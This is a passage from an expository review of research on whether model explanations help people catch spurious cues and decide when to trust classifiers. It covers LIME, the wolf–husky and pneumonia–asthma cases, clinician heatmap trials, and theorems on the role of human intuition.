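A warning that an input is unfamiliar can still mislead people, because the model may be right on unfamiliar inputs. On the short biographies in BIOS, the model's accuracy had fallen to 76.6%, but unassisted people reached only 68.4%. People who responded to a warning by relying on their own judgement for all of these biographies could expect to be about 8 percentage points less accurate than the model.

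## Can explanations show that a model will fail before it meets new data?

A score that marks an input as unfamiliar is available only once the model is in use. Explanations might be more valuable earlier, when someone is deciding whether to use the model. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) distinguished trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed.

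In terms of the earlier formula, judging a model means forecasting a, its accuracy on new data, while judging its answers one by one determines q1 and q0. If a model gives the right answer for a bad reason, the reason doesn't matter to the person deciding that case, but it is a warning to the person deciding whether to deploy the model. An engineer could therefore reject a model even if every answer she saw was correct. She can also spend longer on the explanations, since her one decision covers every later case. But even if she correctly predicts that the model will do badly on new data, she won't know which of its answers will be wrong.

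### How a spurious cue works

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to it. Ribeiro and colleagues created artificial ones for a simulation. In the training data, each cue appeared in 10% of the examples in one class and 20% in the other. If the classes are equally common, an example with the cue is twice as likely to come from the second class, so a model gains accuracy by using the cue. In the new data, the cue appeared in 10% of the examples in each class, so it no longer helped predict the label. Testing the model on held-out examples from the original source wouldn't expose the problem, because the cue still predicts the label there.

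Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts to online discussion groups, to separate posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The word "Posting", which comes from the message headers, appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. Anyone who sees that the classifier depends on "Posting" can predict that it will do badly on text from elsewhere, without looking at any such text. This works only if the explanation shows the cue and the person recognises that it shouldn't matter.

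An unreliable cue can be harder to recognize when it carries some real information. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model of deaths in intensive care in which a priest's visit strongly predicted imminent death. The link makes sense, but the model could go wrong wherever religious visits follow a different pattern.

### Choosing between two text classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, an explanation method. To explain a decision about a document, LIME deletes random sets of words, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results, with versions closer to the original counting more. The explanation is the few words with the largest weights in the linear model.

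They tested whether these explanations help people choose between two classifiers. The first learned from the original newsgroup posts, and the second from the same posts after the researchers had removed many features that wouldn't generalise. The first was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% versus 88.6%) but much less accurate on a new collection of web pages, with 819 about each subject (57.3% versus 69.0%). Anyone who relied on held-out accuracy would therefore have chosen the classifier that did worse on the new data.

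The participants were crowdworkers with a basic knowledge of religion. Each saw six documents, with up to six important words for each classifier shown side by side, and chose the classifier that would do better in the real world. The four groups of 100 differed in the explanation method (LIME or a simpler one) and in how the researchers picked the documents. All four groups were good at identifying the better classifier, and the group given LIME and carefully picked documents did best.

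The choice of documents matters because people can't object to a cue they never see. If six documents are picked at random, a cue present in 22% of the collection has a 77% chance of appearing at least once (1 − 0.78⁶), while a cue present in 2% has an 11% chance. The better procedure for choosing documents scored each word by how much it contributed to explanations across the whole collection, then picked documents whose explanations together included words with the highest total score. A rare cue scores low under this rule, so people could still miss it.

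No group saw the documents and predictions without the highlighted words, so the experiment doesn't measure what the explanations added. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study whose participants looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on 20 Newsgroups and still didn't notice the serious problems in the data. That suggests the explanations mattered, but the two studies differed in other ways too. The task was also easier than most real decisions. Participants knew they had to choose one of two classifiers, and the researchers had made the better one by removing the kind of words participants would object to. A person with a single model has to decide whether it is good enough, and even the better classifier here was wrong on 31% of the web pages.

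In a second experiment, crowdworkers tried to repair the worse classifier. Ten people each saw 10 documents with 10 important words in each, and marked words for deletion. The researchers retrained the classifier without the words each person had marked, showed each new version to five more people, and repeated this once more, ending with 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages improved, although the crowdworkers didn't know these pages existed. This is more direct evidence that explanations can help people prevent a failure on new data, though again no group worked without explanations. The words to delete were easy to recognise, since the crowdworkers agreed closely on them. With the better choice of documents, they removed about 200 words on average, and at least half of the crowdworkers had marked 174 of these.

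### Wolves in the snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

Twenty-seven graduate students, who had all taken a machine-learning course, saw 10 of the classifier's predictions. Eight were right, and the two wrong ones were for photographs of a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. At first, 10 of the students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. The students then saw the same photographs with explanations that displayed only the image regions behind each prediction. After that, 3 trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the snow.

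This is a large change, but some of it might have come from the students looking at the photographs again after answering questions about how the classifier worked. *Two4Two* (2021) criticised the lack of a baseline in this and other studies. Nearly half of the students had thought of snow before they saw the explanations, helped by two well-chosen examples of the classifier's mistakes. Because they never saw a sound classifier, the experiment can't show whether the explanations would have made them reject one too. Later accounts often leave out how artificial the test was. *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes the snow classifier as a "famous phenomenon".

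*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) repeated the wolf and husky task with better controls. Participants studied five examples and then predicted the classifier's output on seven new ones. One group had no explanations, and another had maps that showed whatever stood out visually in each picture and carried no information about the classifier. The study found that these maps made people worse at predicting a classifier than having no explanation did. So if real explanations help, it is probably not just because they make people look more closely at the pictures.

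### A model that found asthma protective

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project in the United States that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One system learned readable rules, including a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

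If a hospital had used this rule to decide whom to admit, it would have sent asthmatics home without the intensive care that had made the rule true. Testing on held-out patients couldn't have revealed the danger, because the asthmatics among them had received the same care. To see it, someone had to know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and work out why asthmatics appeared to be at lower risk in the records.

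The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers knew how to correct it but rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need correcting. They chose logistic regression, which was less accurate but readable.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that was both accurate and readable. It computes

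log-odds of death = constant + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where each fⱼ is a curve for one attribute, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of attributes. With 46 attributes and 10 pairs, a doctor could look through the entire model. The data covered 14,199 patients. The model's AUC, which is the chance that it gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random survivor, was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression.

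The asthma pattern appeared again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. An expert can correct such a term by deleting it or redrawing its curve. According to a later conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the 1990s team missed the chest pain problem because the rule-based system had no rule about it. Chest pain is the best example of an explanation revealing a cue that nobody had been looking for, although the asthma case had taught the researchers what kind of pattern to look for.

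The case study is limited evidence about people because it had no comparison group and the researchers left the two new patterns for further investigation. A surprising curve can also have several explanations. Predicted risk jumps at about age 67, perhaps because retirement changes people's activity or insurance, and again at 86, perhaps because doctors treat the very old differently or because the model is wrong. A reader of such a model can find many suspicious patterns without knowing which will fail elsewhere.

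### When nobody names the cue

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, argued that the success stories mostly concerned cues someone already suspected. They planted three cues in training images: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. To check whether a model relied on a cue, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes and measured how often the answer switched to the cue's class. They required a rate above 85% for a "spurious" model and below 10% for a "normal" one.

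They then compared heatmaps, which mark the pixels that most affect a model's answer, with an ideal map that marked only the cue. On their similarity score, unrelated images get almost zero and anything above 0.75 is high. On hand X-rays, the simplest kind of heatmap scored 0.65 for the tag but only 0.21 for the blur. Unlike the tag, the blur has no specific location for a heatmap to mark, because it affects the whole background.

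A highlighted tag was very weak evidence that a model relied on it. On dog photographs with the tag, heatmaps from the model that relied on it scored 0.71, and heatmaps from the normal model, which ignored it, scored 0.76.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested a concept-based method, TCAV, in which the user supplies example images of a concept and measures how strongly a class depends on it. TCAV detected the tag when they tested for it and raised no false alarm on the normal model. But when they tested only ordinary anatomical concepts, such as the wrist, the results for the two models were statistically indistinguishable. A third method lists the training images that most influenced an answer. It can expose the tag only if the user picks a tagged image to explain and notices that the listed images are tagged too.

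In the study's experiment with people, 200 participants rated whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned a randomly chosen half of the participants that spurious cues might be present. The table gives the median ratings.

| Display | Normal model, unwarned | Spurious model, unwarned | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, warned |
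|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that unwarned participants didn't definitively reject the spurious model with any method. That is right, since a rating of 3 is neutral, but some explanations helped. Unwarned participants who saw heatmaps or concept scores rated the spurious model a point below the normal one, while those who saw only predictions rated the two equally. Training images just made people less enthusiastic about both models.

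The warning alone didn't solve the problem either. It didn't change the median ratings of participants who saw heatmaps, and the only participants who rejected the spurious model were those who had both the warning and concept scores. So people did best when they suspected a cue and had a display that named it. Medians on a five-point scale are a crude measure, however, and it is presumably noise that warned participants who saw only predictions preferred the spurious model.

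*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. It proposed a metric to compare how well different kinds of explanation distinguish spurious models from normal ones. Such a metric can show that an explanation contains the information needed to tell them apart, but people may still not notice it or know what it means.

### Clinicians and biased models

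Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The University of Michigan described the study in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

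Each clinician judged two patients without AI, then six with a model's predictions. For three of the six, the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and for the other three from a systematically biased one, such as a model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The study randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps as well and 231 to see only the predictions, so it has the prediction-only group that Ribeiro and colleagues lacked.

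Without AI, clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them. The estimated benefit of heatmaps with the biased models was about 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). That interval includes a useful benefit, but the heatmaps clearly didn't solve the problem, because clinicians who had them still fell to about 64% accuracy and would have stayed at about 73% if they had ignored the biased models.

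The researchers had tried to make the flaw obvious. The heatmaps for the biased models marked areas unrelated to the disease, such as bones, whose density reflects age. Jabbour said in an interview for MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* that the team had expected clinicians to notice and stop relying on the predictions. A clinician only needed to doubt a diagnosis of pneumonia based on the collarbones, not work out that the model was using age.

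Perhaps the clinicians didn't understand the heatmaps, or didn't treat them as a reason to reject an answer. Each clinician also saw only three biased predictions, while diagnosing patients. Someone auditing the same model could have looked at dozens of heatmaps and noticed that they kept marking bone. The study is therefore stronger evidence against relying on clinicians to catch a biased model as they work than against inspecting the model with heatmaps beforehand. But regulators had hoped that clinicians could catch such errors, and the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance calls for software that lets them review the reasoning behind its advice.

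### Recognising a cue without suspecting it

These studies suggest that people don't always need to suspect a cue in advance. Crowdworkers had no reason to expect the word "Posting", and nobody in the 1990s project had flagged chest pain. Both displays showed the cue in terms people understood, and people could see at once that it was suspicious. Prior suspicion matters more when users have to choose what to test, as with concept scores, or interpret a display that shows only a location.

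More recent work shows how easily a display can leave out the cue. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. It was 93.7% accurate, slightly worse than predicting that everyone would pass (94.8%). Each of the 83 participants reviewed eight candidates, seeing each candidate's profile, including race and gender, and the model's prediction. One group also saw accuracy statistics, and another saw these plus charts of the candidate's attributes and the true results of similar candidates.

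All of this information was accurate, but none of it showed which attributes the model used. Participants who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups, and overreliance rose from 75.3% to 89.3%. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people noticed a problem involving race or gender, a larger share than in either of the other groups. Nobody in any group fully identified what the model was doing. Correll and colleagues chose these displays to mislead, so the result doesn't apply to a list of the two attributes the model used, which would have revealed the bias. But it shows that extra detail can make people less likely to find a cue, even when they can see the attributes that make it up.

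Even when an explanation names the cue, readers may not be able to tell whether the model will fail on new data. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) interviewed people about words that a model used to detect fake reviews. When participants couldn't make sense of a word, they ignored it or made up a reason unrelated to how the model worked. "Chicago" is as visible as "Posting", but a reader can't easily tell whether it reflects how people write fake reviews or an accident of the dataset. When a language model described broader patterns behind the words, participants could compare the detection model's reasoning with their own, but they tended to accept descriptions that matched what they already believed.

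Other researchers try to address the main weakness that Adebayo and colleagues identified by having software list candidate cues, so that the user doesn't have to guess them. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, extract the moments of sound behind a classifier's decisions, have AI models describe them in words, and collect the descriptions that recur for a person to audit. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, do something similar for images, without needing anyone to label the possible biases first. *DEXTER* (2025) found that none of the five most important features for an image classifier's "dog sled" class included a sled, which anyone could recognise as a problem.

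The auditor still has to decide which items on the list are spurious, and tests of that step can make it too easy. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) asked people to mark spurious concepts in two image classifiers, but first gave them the example of a wolf classifier that relied on snow. The researchers had also added some potentially spurious concepts to the list for one of the classifiers. Participants therefore knew what kind of fault to look for and that there was probably one to find. An engineer auditing a real model wouldn't know whether it had a fault, and would also need to avoid deleting concepts that look irrelevant but remain useful on new data.

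## Can an explanation help someone who knows nothing about the task?

The crowdworkers who objected to the word "Posting" could read English and knew something about religion. To someone who couldn't read, the highlighted word would have meant nothing. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that this limit is general. They offer a proof that the usual kinds of explanation can't improve a person's decisions more than the model's answer alone does, unless the person has some intuition about the task.

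If Chen and colleagues are right, the small average benefit of explanations is less surprising, because many experiments use tasks that participants know little about. They think this may be why people were still poor at spotting fake reviews even with explanations. But the proof has two premises that do not hold for some explanations.

### The task, the model and its errors

The theory describes a decision problem with three functions. The task boundary, f, gives the true answer for each input, and the model boundary, g, gives the model's answer. The word "boundary" comes from picturing the inputs as points on a map, with a line separating those whose answer is yes from those whose answer is no. Model error, z, marks the inputs where f and g differ:

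z(x) = 1 if f(x) ≠ g(x), and 0 otherwise.

On the map, the model's errors lie between the two lines.

A person has only approximations of these functions: a belief about the true answer (fᴴ), an expectation of what the model will answer (gᴴ), and an opinion about whether the model is wrong (zᴴ). All three depend on the person's task-specific intuition, H. In diagnosing prostate cancer, H might include knowing where the prostate is and knowing that dark areas can indicate a tumour. It doesn't include general abilities, such as telling the colours of a heatmap apart.

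Chen and colleagues sorted 32 earlier experiments by which approximation they measured. Asking people to guess a model's output measures gᴴ, their reliance on the model measures zᴴ, and their final accuracy measures fᴴ. One can improve without another, since someone may become very good at predicting a model without getting any better at telling when it is wrong. But in a two-option task where the person can see the model's answer, fᴴ and zᴴ are equivalent, because knowing that the answer is wrong means knowing the right one.

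### The two theorems

Under Theorem 1, an explanation computed from g alone can help people who can't see the model's answer by improving gᴴ, their idea of what the model will answer. Only the explanation connects their guess to the model's behaviour.

In AI-assisted decisions, people usually see the AI's answer. Theorem 2 states that, in this case, an explanation computed from g alone can't improve fᴴ or zᴴ more than the answer already does, unless we make assumptions about the person's intuition.

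The proof treats emulation and discovery tasks separately. For emulation tasks, Chen and colleagues assume that the person knows the true answer to every case. The person can therefore tell whether the model is wrong by comparing its answer with the true one, so an explanation cannot improve their judgment.

In discovery tasks, the explanation comes from g, so it contains no information about the true answer that isn't already in g. By assumption, the model's answer is the best that g can provide, so nothing else in g would improve it. A person with no intuition about the task therefore does best to accept every answer, whatever the explanation.

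As a corollary, complementary performance is impossible in discovery tasks without assumptions about human intuition. In the earlier formula, someone who accepts every answer has q1 = 1 and q0 = 0, so their accuracy is a, the same as the model's.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who sorts texts by topic but understands no human language. If an explanation highlights "basketball" in a text that the model has assigned to sport, the alien can learn something about g, namely that the model associates this string with sport. But because the alien has no idea what basketball is, it can't tell whether the association is sensible, and so it learns nothing about f or z.

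A developer who can read the texts, by contrast, knows the true topic of each one, so when she learns how the model works, she can compare that with how the task works and predict where the model will fail. This is how Theorem 1 accounts for the success of explanations in debugging, including the newsgroup experiment.

The assumption about emulation tasks is too strong for most experiments. Participants in the used-car study, for example, were often wrong about prices that experts had judged. A task can be an emulation task for the experts who set the answers and close to a discovery task for everyone else. Chen and colleagues allow for this by placing the two kinds of task at opposite ends of a spectrum. Theorem 2 gives no reason to think that explanations are useless for people in the middle of that spectrum.

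One can reach the corollary another way, by asking what the model's answer is worth to someone who already knows something. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the value v of a piece of information as the most that it could reduce a decision-maker's expected loss. If H is what the person knows and A is the AI's signal, the AI adds

v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H).

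For the alien, H is worthless, so v(A, H) equals v(A), and the two together can do no better than the model alone.

A little knowledge of the task can make an AI's signal much more useful than it would be on its own. Amin and colleagues give the example of a rare disease that doctors treat only when confident of the diagnosis. A doctor's bedside observations and an AI's analysis of laboratory tests might each be too weak to justify treatment, but strong enough together.

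### Relevance and mechanism

Chen and colleagues describe two ways intuition could make an explanation useful. In the first, the explanation activates something the person already knows about relevance or mechanism.

Relevance is whether a feature should matter at all. Someone who sees that a prediction of reoffending depends on race may decide that the model is using the wrong information. Mechanism is how a feature should matter. A person may think education is relevant because it makes reoffending less likely. If the explanation shows that a defendant's degree pushed the model towards predicting a new offence, the person has a reason to doubt the prediction. In both cases, the person already had the belief but needed the explanation to see that the model conflicted with it.

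Acting on objections to a model's answers improves decisions only if the objections coincide with the model's errors. Chen and colleagues say that a correlation between the two can produce complementary performance, but a weak correlation isn't enough for a person who acts on every objection. In a two-option task with an 80% accurate model, such a person outperforms the model alone only if the share of wrong answers they object to is more than four times the share of right ones. Someone who objects to 30% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones is clearly better than chance at detecting errors, but would lose 2 percentage points of accuracy by acting on every objection. With a 60% accurate model, the same person would gain 6 points.

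A more careful person with a weak objection to the model's answer would keep the answer but be less confident in it. To do this, they would need some idea of how accurate the model is and how reliable their own objections are, which is another kind of knowledge.

### Learning something new

Second, an explanation can teach people something about the task. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake hotel review. The fake reviews in the dataset came from crowdworkers writing about hotels in Chicago, and people who invent a hotel stay are less likely to mention specific details, such as the street or neighbourhood. Someone who worked this out from the highlighted word would have a new theory of how people write fake reviews, which they could apply to reviews that the model gets wrong.

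This is a lot to work out from one highlighted word, as the later interviews about such words suggest.

Even the alien could learn from explanations over time. After enough texts, it might remember that "basketball" goes with sport and start sorting texts without the model. Its accuracy could rise from guessing to nearly a, the model's accuracy. It would understand the task better, but it would also have learned the model's mistakes. Chen and colleagues extend the theory to learning over several cases and also conclude that people without their own intuition can't do better than the model.

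Outcome feedback would remove this limit because the feedback comes from f. If the alien found out the correct topic after each text, it could learn which highlighted strings tend to accompany errors. In the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, explanations looked more useful alongside feedback, which is consistent with this idea but doesn't test it.

### Explanations that break the premises

The proof requires that the explanation come from g alone and that g contain nothing that would improve g's answer. Many explanations satisfy both premises, including most feature-based and counterfactual ones. But there are several ways to violate the premises or get around them, and some would help even the alien.

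An explanation may reveal the model's margin, which is how close the model came to giving a different answer. Suppose the model estimates a probability for each of two topics and chooses the likelier one, so that its answer is the best it can give, as the proof requires. The alien sees the same answer whether the probability was 51% or 99%. If these probabilities are accurate, revealing them shows the alien which answers are more likely to be wrong. The proof shows that an explanation adds nothing once all of g is known, but the alien has seen only one output of g.

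Feature-based explanations can unintentionally reveal the margin, which is how close the model's decision was. In a linear model like those used by Liu and colleagues, the weights add up to the score that determines the answer. Someone who knows nothing about the task could therefore estimate the margin roughly by comparing the amount of colour on each side of the display, even without understanding any of the words.

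In a two-option task where only accuracy matters, the margin doesn't help the alien, because an answer with a 51% chance of being right is still better than the alternative. The margin does help if the alien can pass doubtful cases to someone else, or if one kind of mistake is worse than the other.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, give a medical example that shows why. A physician who orders a biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise, and a physician who doesn't order one gets a fixed score between 0 and 1. Suppose that fixed score is 0.2, and the model answers "no disease" for two equally common groups of patients, whose real chances of disease are 5% and 40%. A physician who sees only the answer can't tell the groups apart, so her best policy is to order a biopsy for everyone, for an average score of 0.225. If she sees the probabilities,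 she can order biopsies only for the second group and average 0.3. She can do this without knowing any medicine, as long as she understands the scoring.

Example-based explanations often include true answers, which come from f. If the model labels a text as politics but the explanation shows that the five most similar past texts were all about sport, the alien has a reason to doubt the model. A good model should already have learned from those texts, so the examples may seldom reveal anything it missed. Still, Theorem 2 doesn't rule out a benefit, because the explanation doesn't come from g alone.

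Chen and colleagues recommend using this escape deliberately, by including information about f and z in explanations. For example, the display could state that the model is 90% accurate when it relies on the word "Chicago". Suppose a model is 80% accurate overall in a two-topic task, but only 30% accurate on the tenth of texts where it relies on a particular word. An alien who knew this could reverse those answers and accept the rest, reaching 84% accuracy with no intuition about the task. But a developer with the same statistics could program the computer to reverse the answers, so this gain is a weak reason to involve the alien.

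Explanations can also state facts that a person can look up or test. A language model might explain that 8,633 is not prime because it equals 89 × 97. The explanation comes entirely from the model, but someone with no idea which numbers tend to be prime can still check the answer by multiplying the two numbers, and the new information comes from that multiplication. Chen and colleagues could reply that knowing how to multiply is a task-specific intuition, but if every ability that makes an explanation useful counts as intuition, the theorem becomes true almost by definition.

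Some explanations supply facts about the world directly, which a list of a classifier's weights does not. *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026) tested explanations for people who had to find a route but knew only part of their surroundings. The researchers used a computational model to score each explanation by how much it should help such a person plan. People who got higher-scoring explanations rated them as more helpful and took shorter routes.

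The premise that g holds nothing better than its answer is also doubtful for models that write out their reasoning. A language model may do a calculation correctly and then copy the wrong total into its answer. A reader who compared the calculation with the answer could correct the answer using only the explanation.

### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation either

Guo, Ustun and Hullman start from the opposite extreme to the alien. Their ideal reasoner knows exactly how the inputs, the model's answers and the explanations relate to the truth, and always chooses the action with the highest expected score. Let R be that score, given whatever the reasoner can see. They prove that

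R(input, answer, explanation) = R(input, answer).

The explanation adds nothing because it is a fixed function of the input and the answer, so the reasoner could have computed it. If the reasoner also sees everything the model sees, the model's answer adds nothing either.

So explanations of this kind can't help someone who knows everything about the task, and under Theorem 2's premises they can't help someone who knows nothing. Any benefit must go to people in between, who know something relevant but don't make full use of the information they have. Guo, Ustun and Hullman say that offering people an explanation assumes they are irrational. In practice this mostly means that they have limited time, attention and ability to calculate. However, even an ideal reasoner would benefit from an explanation that mentions information they haven't seen, such as a result from blood tests that a doctor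 hasn't opened.

They describe two kinds of imperfect decision-maker who could benefit from an explanation. One reads the input badly, like a shopper who overlooks a line in a car listing, and an explanation can highlight what they missed. The other has accurate beliefs but doesn't reliably choose the best action. This person can compare the highlighted features with the ones they would have used, estimate how likely the model is to be right, and weigh its answer to match. That comparison is close to what Chen and colleagues mean by relevance and mechanism.

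Guo, Ustun and Hullman also consider someone who knows nothing about how the inputs or the model's answers relate to the truth. This person has no grounds for judging an explanation and could benefit from one only if it contained direct evidence about the true answer, such as the probability that the model is right. This reasoning differs from that of Theorem 2 but leads to the same main conclusion and one of the same exceptions.

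Amin and colleagues model the benefit of AI advice as the value of its new information minus a penalty for using it badly. In this model, an explanation that contains no new information can help only by reducing the penalty. This suggests that people with partial knowledge of the task would benefit from such an explanation by using the advice better.

The penalty they study arises when a doctor double counts evidence, treating an AI's recommendation as independent when it already reflects a test result the doctor has seen. If the doctor and the AI share a moderate amount of evidence, a weak AI makes this doctor's decisions worse, and only a sufficiently strong one improves them. If they share a lot, it is always best to rely on either the doctor alone or the AI alone. An explanation that named the test result would prevent the double counting only if the doctor knew enough to recognise the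 overlap.

### Measuring how much an explanation could add

Guo, Ustun and Hullman use the ideal reasoner to judge experiments. They first calculate how much better it would do with the input than without it, which is the most any explanation could help someone get from the input. Next they calculate how much of this gain people's own decisions already capture. The rest is the room for improvement. Finally, they measure how much the explanation changes people's actual scores.

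They applied this to two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the available improvement. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and their decisions already reflected almost everything in the explanations. Explanations raised accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points on the hotel reviews and changed it by −2 to +1 points on the product reviews.

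Explanations helped more on the task that people knew less about, which seems to count against Chen and colleagues' view. But one of the explanations for the fake reviews highlighted words at random, and it still raised accuracy by 7 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 10), compared with 10 points (7 to 13) for the real highlights. Random highlights contain no information about the model's reasons, so most of the benefit probably came from something else.

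The room for improvement is also a poor guide to what people with no intuition can achieve. It is largest when their decisions contain no information, so by this measure the alien has the most to gain. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) proposes a similar benchmark, in which an ideal reasoner chooses case by case between a person's judgement and a model's. If a model is 80% accurate in a two-option task and the person decides by flipping a coin, a reasoner who always knew which to trust would reach 90%, because the coin is right on half of the model's errors. Nobody could do this without knowing a lot about the task. These benchmarks can show that an explanation has little chance of helping, but a high score doesn't mean that the person can use the explanation.

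Explanations can provide more useful information when the question is about the model itself. In a simulated audit, Guo, Ustun and Hullman asked whether a text model had learned from toxic comments. The explanations described patterns active inside the model, and the three most important patterns contained nearly all the information needed to answer. But the language model standing in for a human auditor used little of that information, improving by only 2 points with three patterns and 4 points with five.

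### An explanation that draws on the truth

In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared an explanation computed from the model alone with one that also used true answers. They asked 421 people to each estimate the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, first alone and then again after seeing a model's estimates. The researchers disguised two of the six attributes, the year of remodelling and the rating of materials and finish, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" with rescaled values, so participants had little intuition about them.

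One of the two models used all six attributes, including the two that participants couldn't interpret, and the other used only the four they could. The researchers added noise to the first model's inputs to make the models about equally accurate.

With the first model, people who saw only its estimates reduced their error by 5.96 percentage points, where error is a percentage of the true price. People who also saw SHAP values, a standard feature-based explanation, reduced it by 5.88 points. A third group saw SHAP values with highlights on the attributes that accounted for most of the estimate's advantage over human guesses, and reduced their error by 6.94 points. The researchers calculated these highlights from true prices and other people's guesses.

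The experiment included a prediction-only group for comparison. The standard explanation was based on the model alone and did not improve accuracy, as Theorem 2 would suggest for attributes that people know nothing about. The highlights were based on both f and what people tend to miss, and they improved accuracy slightly, by about one point.

The highlights may have worked simply by persuading people to trust a model that knew more than they did. With the second model, people who saw the same kind of explanation reduced their error by 5.31 points, less than the 5.96-point average for that model's three groups. So the highlights weren't helpful in general, and may have made people too wary of a model that was just as accurate. Guo, Wu and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept because they created the gap in people's knowledge.

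### Predicting income with and without intuition

Chen and colleagues also hid the meaning of attributes, in their case to study how intuition affects whether people follow a model. They asked 242 crowdworkers to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant judged eight profiles that listed only education and age. Each profile came with a prediction and a highlight on the attribute that had supposedly mattered most. The researchers made up the predictions and highlights to control how well these matched people's intuition.

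The display named the two attributes for 136 participants. The other 106 saw "feature A" and "feature B" with values between 0 and 1. In the paper's main text, participants who saw anonymous features agreed with the model 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% for those who saw named ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that people without intuition tend to rely on the model.

That figure is uncertain because a table in the paper's appendix lists agreement rates between 39% and 49% for the anonymous-feature group on each of the eight kinds of profile, and these can't average 70.64%. If the table is right, the result is reversed, and people agreed with the model more when they could see what the attributes were.

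Even if the main text is right, the size of the gap depends on which predictions the researchers invented. Every profile described either someone aged 23 to 26 with a master's degree or someone aged 46 to 49 with a middle-school education. Anyone who thinks education matters more than age would expect the younger person to earn more. The invented model predicted the opposite in half the cases, so a participant who ignored the model and followed this intuition would have agreed with it exactly 50% of the time. If the model had usually matched people's intuition, the group with named features could easily have agreed with it more often than the other group.

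The anonymous-feature group also didn't follow the theory, under which people without intuition should accept every answer. They rejected about 29%, according to the figure in the main text. If the model had been 80% accurate and these rejections were random, the group would have been right only 62% of the time. The instructions may have encouraged rejections by saying that the explanation would hopefully help people identify the AI's mistakes.

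A second, more informative comparison covers the 70 participants in the named-feature group who said that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. Each participant saw two profiles of each of the following kinds.

| Model's answer | Highlighted attribute | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fits their intuition | Education | 90.71% |
| Fits their intuition | Age | 83.57% |
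| Contradicts their intuition | Age | 25.00% |
| Contradicts their intuition | Education | 22.14% |

The model gave the same answers in the first two rows, so the 7-point difference must come from the explanation (p = 0.017). The highlight on age violated participants' intuition about relevance, because age was the less important attribute, and about mechanism, because it implied that a 24-year-old would earn more for being young.

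The last two rows also differ only in the explanation, and agreement differs by just 3 points. Changing the model's answer changed agreement far more, by about 59 points when the highlight was on age and 69 when it was on education. These participants mostly followed the model when it gave the answer they already expected, and the reasons made a small difference. Since everyone saw an explanation, it is unclear whether sensible reasons increased agreement or strange ones reduced it.

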